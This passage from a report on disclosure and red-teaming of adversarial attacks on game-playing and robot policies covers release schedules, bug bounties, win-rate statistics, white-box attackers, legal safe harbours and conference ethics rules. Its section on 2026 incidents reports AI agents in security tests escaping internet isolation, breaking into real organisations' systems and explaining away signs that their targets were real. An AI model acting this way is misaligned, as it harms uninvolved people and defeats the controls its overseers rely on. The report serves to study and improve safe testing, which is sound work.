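| Description of the method and simulator results | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Attackers trained on simulated robots | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Training code | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
| Recordings of the robot failing | Day 0 | No early access | Day 90 if people can't copy the cart's movements, otherwise day 365 |
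| Attacker trained on the robot | Day 0 | Only as a hosted test, for owners of the robot | Never |

The schedule leaves time before day 90 for another group to rerun the simulator experiments. The researchers should also ask someone to steer the cart by hand, since this determines when they can publish the recordings.

If a skilled reader needs 30 days to rebuild the method, other developers have 30 days before that reader can use it and 90 days before people who wait for the code can. In 30 days a developer can test a product and perhaps restrict its use, but retraining may take much longer, as it did for KataGo.

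The attacker trained on the robot stays private because the maker and owners are almost the only people who could use it to protect the robot. Once the code is public, withholding the attacker protects the robot only from people who can't or won't spend $5,000 to train their own. The paper should say that the attacker will stay private, so that nobody waits for its release.

The dates may have to change. If another group publishes an equally efficient trainer on day 40, attackers already have what they need, and the researchers should release their own code at once so that developers can use it too. The researchers can still keep the robot's weakness private until day 90. If the maker reports that it cannot fix the robot, waiting longer gains little, and the owners should hear about the weakness early enough to keep carts out of the robot's aisles.

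## Red teaming: attacks made with permission

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The owner and the testers agree on a scope, which sets out what the testers may attack, how and when, and the testers promise to report what they find. The maker of the warehouse robot could have learned about the cart this way before it sold any robots.

Suppose the maker of the draughts app gives a customer a copy and asks him to beat it. He can train as many attackers as he likes against the copy, but he can't touch the company's servers or other people's accounts, and he must send the company the games he wins. If he does the same thing without asking, on a copy he bought, he is doing independent research. He may be just as careful, but he and the company haven't agreed on what is off limits, and he hasn't promised it a report.

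A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw in certain products. The company gives permission in advance to strangers, so it has to publish the rules. IBM, for example, tells outside researchers to stop testing once they establish that a flaw exists, to notify the company immediately, and not to use the flaw to reach other systems. Bounty hunters usually get no more access than the public has, but a company can show an invited red team almost anything.

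### Playing a public bot in order to beat it

Some testing falls between these categories. For example, a researcher might look for weaknesses in a bot on a public Go server by playing it under the ordinary rules, as anyone can. The Go expert who beat JBXKata005 on the KGS server did roughly this. The bot's operator had permitted the games, but accepting a game is not the same as agreeing to a test with a scope and a final report, so this is better described as independent research than as red teaming.

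It also does very little harm if the researcher plays only a few games by hand. Training the cyclic attacker on the same server, however, would take a million games, which would tie up the bot for years and probably break the server's rules on automated play. A researcher who wants to repeat what the two Norwegian day traders did to a broker's robot should ask the broker first, since the broker would lose real money and the court only narrowly acquitted the traders.

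### Why a failed attack proves little

A trained attacker gives the tester a lower bound on exploitability, since the best possible opponent would do at least as well. Let $w(\alpha)$ be the share of games that attacker $\alpha$ wins. If a tester trains $k$ attackers, then

$$\max_{i \le k} w(\alpha_i) \;\le\; \max_{\alpha} w(\alpha),$$

where the right-hand side covers every possible attacker. An attacker that wins 80% of its games proves that the best possible one wins at least 80%. If all $k$ attackers lose every game, the inequality only says that the best possible attacker wins at least 0%, which everybody knew already.

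KataGo's May 2023 network is an example of how large the gap can be. The original cyclic attacker lost all 50 of its games against this network at 32 visits per move. Solving $(1-p)^{50} = 0.05$ gives an upper limit of 5.8% on its true win rate, with 95% confidence. That limit was correct, but only for the original attacker. After more training, the attacker won 47% of its games even at 4,096 visits per move.

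A failed attack is worth reporting if the tester says how hard they tried. A developer who fears a fraudster with $50,000 to spend learns little from a failed attack that used $500 of computing. A failed attack that used $200,000, with better access than the fraudster could get, is more reassuring, although the fraudster might still think of an attack the tester missed.

### What a test report should state

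The table lists what readers need in order to judge a test.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version and settings of the victim | KataGo without search lost 99.9% of its games to the passing attacker, but only 15% with 8 visits per move |
| Access | An attacker that ran the victim's network had an easier job than one that only played against it |
| Computing budget and number of games | These show which outsiders could afford the same attack |
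| Number of attempts, including failures | One success in 20 training runs suggests an attack that is hard to reproduce |
| Win rate, with its interval | A high win rate over 15 games is much less certain than the same rate over 1,000 |
| Whether a new attack followed any retraining | Beating the old attacker doesn't show that the weakness has gone |

The number of attempts also affects the reported win rate. Suppose a tester trains 20 attackers that each win half their games in the long run, and tries each one in 20 games. There is about a 70% chance that at least one of them wins 14 or more, and a report on that one alone would give a win rate of at least 70%. The tester can correct for this by measuring the best attacker again in new games.

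For a win rate $\hat p$ over $n$ games, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games, for which the formula gives an interval of 42% to 52%. The formula is unreliable when there are few games or the win rate is close to 0% or 100%. For the Go expert, who won 14 games out of 15, it gives an upper limit above 100%, while an exact calculation gives an interval of 68% to 99.8%. Neither interval accounts for attackers that nobody trained.

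### Attackers that see inside the victim

An owner who invites testers can give them white-box access to the victim policy. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this access helps an adversarial policy. At each time step, the attacker receives its usual view of the game and information from inside the victim's network.

They used a simulated football game in which each player controls a team of eleven. The 20 victims had each trained for 50 million time steps, first against a rule-based bot and then against another learned player. Against each victim, the researchers trained four kinds of attacker:

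- a black-box attacker, which saw only the game;
- one that also saw the victim's probabilities for its next action and its estimate of how well it was doing;
- one that also saw the activations in a late layer of the victim's network;
- one that saw all of these.

The attacker can use the victim's action probabilities to anticipate its next action. Because one side's gain is roughly the other's loss, the attacker can also reverse the sign of the victim's estimate of its own prospects and use the result as an estimate of the attacker's prospects, which it would otherwise have to learn from scratch.

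All three white-box attackers learned faster than the black-box attacker and finished with more net points per game. The two that saw the activations did as well after 5 million time steps as the black-box attacker did after 50 million. If the extra information made no difference, a lead as large as the weakest white-box attacker's would arise by chance less than once in 150 experiments.

Some of this lead may be due to better football, because Casper and colleagues count any policy that makes the victim fail as adversarial, whether or not it exploits a flaw peculiar to that victim. The method did less well in two other experiments. In one, attackers altered the activations of the language model GPT-2 to make it produce toxic text. White-box attackers again learned faster, but black-box ones had caught up by the end of training. In the other, white-box attackers were not clearly better than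 black-box ones for adversarially training a simulated running robot, so the evidence that the method helps find weaknesses is stronger than the evidence that it helps fix them.

A white-box attacker's score does not always give a fair lower bound on exploitability. It does in the football game, because both players see the same picture and the victim's activations depend only on that picture. A black-box attacker with unlimited training could in principle work out everything the white-box attacker saw. In poker, however, the victim's activations might reveal its cards. An attacker that read the cards this way would in a sense be cheating, and would win far more than any legitimate opponent could.

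### Who benefits from white-box methods

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods give defenders an unusual advantage, because a system's developers normally have white-box access and malicious attackers don't. If so, a tenfold saving from a white-box method is safer to publish than the same saving from a black-box one. A fraudster without access to a company's weights gains nothing directly from the white-box method. Even a leaked attacking policy would be of little use to him, since it needs the victim's activations at every step of the game.

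This advantage disappears when the weights are public. Anyone can download KataGo and read its activations, so outsiders would get the same saving as its developer. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this exception and add that open-source licences sometimes oblige a company to publish its own code. The advantage may also disappear for a draughts app that runs on customers' phones. The company has not published the weights, but every phone has a copy that a capable customer may be able to extract.

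Keeping the weights on a server gives the owner an advantage, but it may be temporary. Casper and colleagues suggest that future attackers might learn a model of the victim from black-box access and use it in place of the real activations. A white-box test can also uncover a trick that, like the ring trick in Go, needs no special access once somebody has seen it. The owner would then have to protect the recorded games as carefully as the weights.

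The same results are relevant to outside audits. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor with only black-box access may miss weaknesses that the developer could have found. An owner reluctant to hand over weights can let auditors run white-box attacks on the owner's computers.

### The legal position of testers

Computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, penalise people for accessing computers without authorisation. A red team is authorised as long as it stays within the agreed scope. Somebody who trains an attacker on their own copy of a program doesn't access anyone else's computer, so these laws are unlikely to be the main worry, although extracting protected weights could raise copyright problems. A company that runs a bounty can remove some of the doubt. GitHub, which hosts software projects, says it considers research that follows its bounty policy "authorized"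 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the DMCA, a US copyright law.

Terms of service can forbid testing that is not a crime. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, AI companies often use restrictive terms to block safety research, or suspend researchers who report flaws. The paper it summarises, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024), examined seven developers of generative AI and found that none fully protected outside researchers.

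Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows established disclosure practices. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to close the researcher's account. They consider it essential that the company not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Otherwise a company embarrassed by a result could decide afterwards that the research had been in bad faith.

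The technical promise may matter more to someone training an adversarial policy, because an automatic filter can flag an account that plays the same victim 10,000 times as abusive, whatever its owner intends.

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties pursue them, according to *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (Help Net Security, 2026). *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the framework also covers people who study safety and other "unexpected" behaviour. This is useful for research on adversarial policies, because an attack that makes a robot fall over when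 a person lies down in front of it doesn't involve hacking.

Adopting a safe harbour is voluntary, and it covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, so a robot maker cannot make promises for the supplier that trained its policy. According to HackerOne's documentation, adopting one also does not add any system to the list that researchers may test, so a company could display the badge and leave its robots off the list.

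New laws may not fill these gaps. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the organisation Disclose.io, examines ten US state bills on advanced AI and finds that none has a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. The bills regulate developers, not researchers. But a Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which gives them a reason to make their models refuse requests that look like attacks. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write reward functions for their attackers, a request that a more cautious model might refuse.

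### What an owner can strike out

Permission often comes with conditions on publication. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

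METR had much more access for a second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could redact information that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

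Although neither review was an attack on a policy, a red team faces the same trade-off between access and freedom to publish. A researcher without permission can publish freely but may never see the weights. Before testing starts, a red team should secure the right to disclose redactions, because an owner who has just seen an embarrassing result has little reason to grant it. The report should then state what the owner could remove and whether it removed anything.

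### Tests that got out in 2026

In 2026, several tests of AI systems harmed people who had not agreed to take part. The agents attacked computers and were language models rather than adversarial policies, but the failures are relevant to anyone who trains an agent to make something fail.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, versions of its Claude model had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional target. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open. The instructions set no limits on where the models could look. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

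Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but later withdrew that description. In a fuller assessment, it reports a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and concludes that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Testers therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that it has left the test.

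During OpenAI's own security tests in July, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

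The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

An attacker that controls a physical cart can endanger people. If its reward depends only on whether the robot crashes, its training doesn't teach it to slow down for a worker in the aisle. A draughts attacker doesn't pose this danger because it can only make draughts moves.

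### A rule for live tests

After these incidents, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it now asks outside testers who use its models with reduced safeguards to isolate the test from the internet by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and confirm that the task is solvable, since agents often look for other routes when it isn't. Testers should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. A monitor should follow each run in real time, and should end the run and alert a person if the agent goes out of scope.

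Most of this also applies to adversarial policies. It suggests that red teams should find and measure the attack on an isolated copy, and use the live system only to confirm it, with the owner's permission. The attacking policy's weights should be frozen by then so that it cannot learn anything new among real people. Someone should watch every run and be able to stop it.

For the warehouse robot, the testers would train the cart in a simulator and run the thousands of rounds needed for a narrow confidence interval there. They would then take the real cart to an empty aisle at night and run it at low speed, with a person at the emergency stop. If the robot drove into the shelves in 7 of 10 runs, the exact 95% interval for the attack's success rate would be 35% to 93%. Ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but the crashes would be enough to show that the weakness exists outside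 the simulator, and the testers should stop after those runs.

Playing a few ordinary games against a public Go bot does not require these precautions, because the worst outcome is that the bot loses. Testing a driving policy requires more of them. The car's owner can consent to a test, but other people on the road cannot, so the testers have to confirm the attack on a closed track.

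## What conferences require and what authors do

Conferences have some say in how researchers disclose attacks, because a researcher who wants to present one has to get it past reviewers. A customer who finds a blunder in a draughts app can post it on a forum without anyone asking whether he told the company first.

A conference publishes its rules for submissions in its call for papers, and the organisers can reject papers that break them. A common practice is what most authors do, whether or not a rule requires it. A norm is something researchers expect of one another and criticise one another for neglecting.

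Authors can pass formal checks and still break a norm. Researchers at the University of Minnesota once tried to slip deliberately flawed code into Linux, a free operating system, without its developers' consent. The university's review board decided the study did not involve human subjects, and a leading security conference accepted the paper. The researchers withdrew it after Linux developers objected. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, say this case helped prompt conferences to set up ethics committees and change their calls for papers.

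### The rules of three security conferences

The table compares the latest calls for papers from three leading security conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), and ACM CCS.

| Conference | Ethics statement | Telling the developer | If authors fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | "strongly encouraged" | The call sets no deadline | Organisers may ask for more information, or reject the paper on ethical grounds |
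| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Required, but may say "None" | "no later than the rebuttal deadline" | Reviewers may reject a paper over an undisclosed vulnerability, and an ethics committee can suggest rejection |
| ACM CCS 2026 | A "MUST" for papers with potential ethical concerns | Authors should discuss steps such as responsible disclosure | Organisers reject the paper without review if a required statement is missing |

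IEEE S&P has the clearest rule about warning developers. It covers software flaws, hardware flaws and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", so it would apply to a warehouse robot's policy. Authors must warn developers by the rebuttal deadline, when their answers to the reviewers' questions are due. The organisers allow a later warning only in exceptional cases.

This rule sets a deadline for warning the developer but no minimum time for a fix. An author who waits until the deadline may leave the developer less than the 90 days that Google's Project Zero allows, since accepted papers must be final within a month and appear immediately afterwards. The conference also lets authors post a preprint, a public draft, during review. An author could therefore publish an attack one month, tell the developer the next and still meet the deadline, although the conference, in its call,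 also expects researchers to avoid "gratuitous harm to affected users".

USENIX can give a developer more time if the authors ask. It normally publishes papers from its first submission round after the final versions are due on 14 January 2027. Authors can request an embargo until the conference opens on 11 August, almost seven months after that deadline, which is long enough for a round of retraining like KataGo's first. But the embargo achieves little if the authors have already posted a preprint.

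All three conferences also encourage authors to share their code so others can check the results. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for keeping code from the public, but asks authors to show it to the reviewers in confidence if they can. ACM CCS suggests partial or redacted versions. Either arrangement lets someone outside the research group check a result before the code is public.

A more efficient way of training attackers may not reveal a vulnerability in any particular product, so the rules about telling developers may not apply to it. In a separate rule, IEEE S&P asks authors to discuss in detail whether and how people could use new attacks and tools for harm.

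### Rules that change every year

USENIX Security first required an ethics section from every paper in 2025. According to Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, this caught many authors off guard and led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. (That presumably counts only early rejections, since leading conferences turn down most papers anyway.)

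For the 2026 conference, USENIX (2025) again said that all papers "MUST have a discussion of research ethics" and threatened to reject papers without one before reading them. It also expected authors to analyse the effects on stakeholders, meaning everyone the research might affect. One laboratory wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) to help other researchers identify stakeholders. For 2027, USENIX made the ethics section optional again, but ACM CCS still refers authors to USENIX's 2026 policy.

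Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 people in the field. Several interviewees warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, with authors having language models write their ethics sections.

None of these rules applies to papers submitted elsewhere, and many papers on attacking policies go to machine learning conferences. Gleave and colleagues published their work on simulated robots at one of these, ICLR, and Huang and colleagues presented their attacks on Atari-playing policies at an ICLR workshop.

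### What three audits counted

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024, when ethics sections were still optional. They read the papers in batches and met to settle doubtful cases, and the lead author rechecked a random 10% of the papers. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers, or 73%.

Most of the 839 papers that did not discuss ethics gave less cause for concern because they contained theory, proofs, system designs or methods for detecting vulnerabilities, and did not report specific vulnerabilities or experiments on people. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (21%) of the other 1,038.

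The researchers found 257 papers that mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. They recorded this separately from discussions of ethics, so the 839 could include papers that never discussed ethics but whose authors had warned a developer. Only 159 papers discussed reducing risks or balancing them against benefits, the most important question for a dual-use method.

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) audited research on attacking and defending language-processing programs. They used keyword searches to select 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024, then checked each for signs of coordinated disclosure, such as the words "contact" and "company". None of the 80 declared a coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics.

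In many of these papers, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves or older public models such as Google's BERT. Lent and colleagues point out that BERT is still widely used, so Google could be warned, and that papers attacking newer commercial models did not mention warnings either. But they did not separately count the papers whose researchers had somebody to warn.

A review of papers alone also cannot show that nobody sent a warning, because authors do not always report one. It could miss private contact such as the feedback that KataGo's developer gave Tseng and colleagues.

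The third audit does separate missing disclosures from unnecessary ones. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025, revised 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced language-model agents for breaking into computers. One author coded the papers, two language models coded them again, and both authors reviewed the disagreements. They marked coordinated disclosure as explicit in one paper and not applicable in the other 53, because only one paper had found a new vulnerability. So 2% of the papers reported a disclosure, as did 100% of those with a vulnerability to disclose, but one paper is too few to estimate a rate.

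The result also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. In nine of the papers, the researchers bypassed a language model's safeguards to make it carry out attacks, and none of these papers reported telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito counted these cases separately, and disclosure would have looked much rarer if they had treated each bypass as a vulnerability.

An auditor of reinforcement learning research would also have to choose what counts as a vulnerability. Nearly every paper ought to include a warning to somebody if each new attack method counts as a vulnerability in all frozen policies, but very few need one if only weaknesses in named products count.

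Happe and Cito found that 31 of the 54 papers acknowledged possible misuse of the work. Only seven of these reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to language-model attackers. Papers that released their code or attack instructions acknowledged possible misuse more often than the rest (70% against 44%), so acknowledging a danger is a poor sign that authors have limited it. Happe and Cito see the same problem in an earlier audit of broader-impact statements for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

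All three audits covered only existing papers, so they would have missed any dangerous project that a researcher abandoned after thinking about its ethics.

### How authors of attack papers have handled disclosure

A few papers on attacking policies illustrate the choices authors make, but this small, hand-picked sample cannot show how common each choice is.

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an attacker that alters a victim agent's commands before its simulated body carries them out. In their impact statement, they hope that awareness of such attacks will "spur the development of RL algorithms with built-in safety mechanisms". They admit that people could use the method maliciously but do not suggest who might. They published their code and do not mention warning any developer.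 They had trained the victim agents themselves, in a simulator.

Lee and colleagues also tested a defence, and they hope that discussing it will discourage misuse. Without the defence, the attacker steered victims to the wrong target 10 or 11 times per run. Retraining the victims against the attack reduced this to 5 or 6, but made them 18% to 19% worse at reaching their proper target when nobody was attacking. Two other ways of training against the attack failed. These results are useful to researchers, but the defence is unlikely to discourage an attacker because it leaves about half the attacks working.

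Other authors handled these questions differently. Peng and colleagues name a competitor of the victim's maker as a possible misuser. Wang and colleagues released their code with the first version of their paper, while Nakash and colleagues promised to release theirs only after coordinated disclosure. KataGo's developer had games played by Tseng and colleagues' new attackers months before their paper appeared.

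### Whether raising awareness is enough

Lent and colleagues report that authors in their field generally justify publishing attacks as a way to "raise awareness". This is a good reason when the people who could fix a weakness do not know about it or how serious it is. For example, KataGo's developer already knew that Go programs misjudged rings but began retraining only after the ring attack.

Raising awareness becomes a weaker reason to publish an attack each time somebody uses it. People who follow this research have known since 2019 that a trained attacker can defeat a frozen policy, so a paper that finds the same weaknesses with a tenth of the resources adds little to their awareness. It needs another justification, such as helping developers test and retrain their policies with fewer resources. But developers can do this only if they get the method in a usable form, and Lent and colleagues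 found that 36% of the papers they examined had no usable public code.

Publication also alerts attackers, who may have more time to act. Lent and colleagues cite the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. That figure covers only widely exploited flaws, and someone attacking a policy would often have to train an adversary first, unless people can copy the attack by hand.

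Authors would make an impact statement more convincing by naming who needs to know about the attack and explaining what those people could do about it. For example, the owner of a warehouse robot can keep carts out of its aisles until the maker has retrained it. If only other researchers learn of the weakness, the owner won't know to do this, and the robot will keep driving into shelves.

### When there is nobody to notify

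Authors who attack simulated victims can reply that there is no developer to warn. This is a good answer for Lee and colleagues, whose victims existed only for their own experiments. Writing to a robot company that had never used them would have achieved nothing.

Researchers who download the policies they attack have more reason to notify someone, because whoever published the policies can warn other users. Gleave and colleagues took their policies from a public collection. There is no sign that anyone relied on these policies for anything important, but a note to the collection's maintainers would have taken very little effort.

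The reply can also conflict with other claims in the same paper. ACM CCS wants research on attacking machine learning to assume an attacker who could plausibly exist, so authors have a reason to stress that their attack is realistic. Lee and colleagues write that a successful attack on a safety-critical system could be extremely costly. If authors claim that their method threatens real robots, readers may reasonably ask which robots are affected and whether their makers know. If they claim that it works only in a simulator, readers have less reason to worry about misuse, but also less reason to worry about the danger the authors say they are warning people about.

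Authors can often resolve this by checking whether any product uses the same policy or a similar one. If they can get a copy, they can try the attack on it in isolation and tell the maker what happened. If they find no such product, one sentence in the paper is enough: "We attacked only policies that we trained ourselves, and we know of no product that uses them." The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy already encourages authors who answer "None" to explain how they reached that conclusion. Such a sentence would let reviewers and auditors tell authors who had nobody to warn from authors who had not thought about it.
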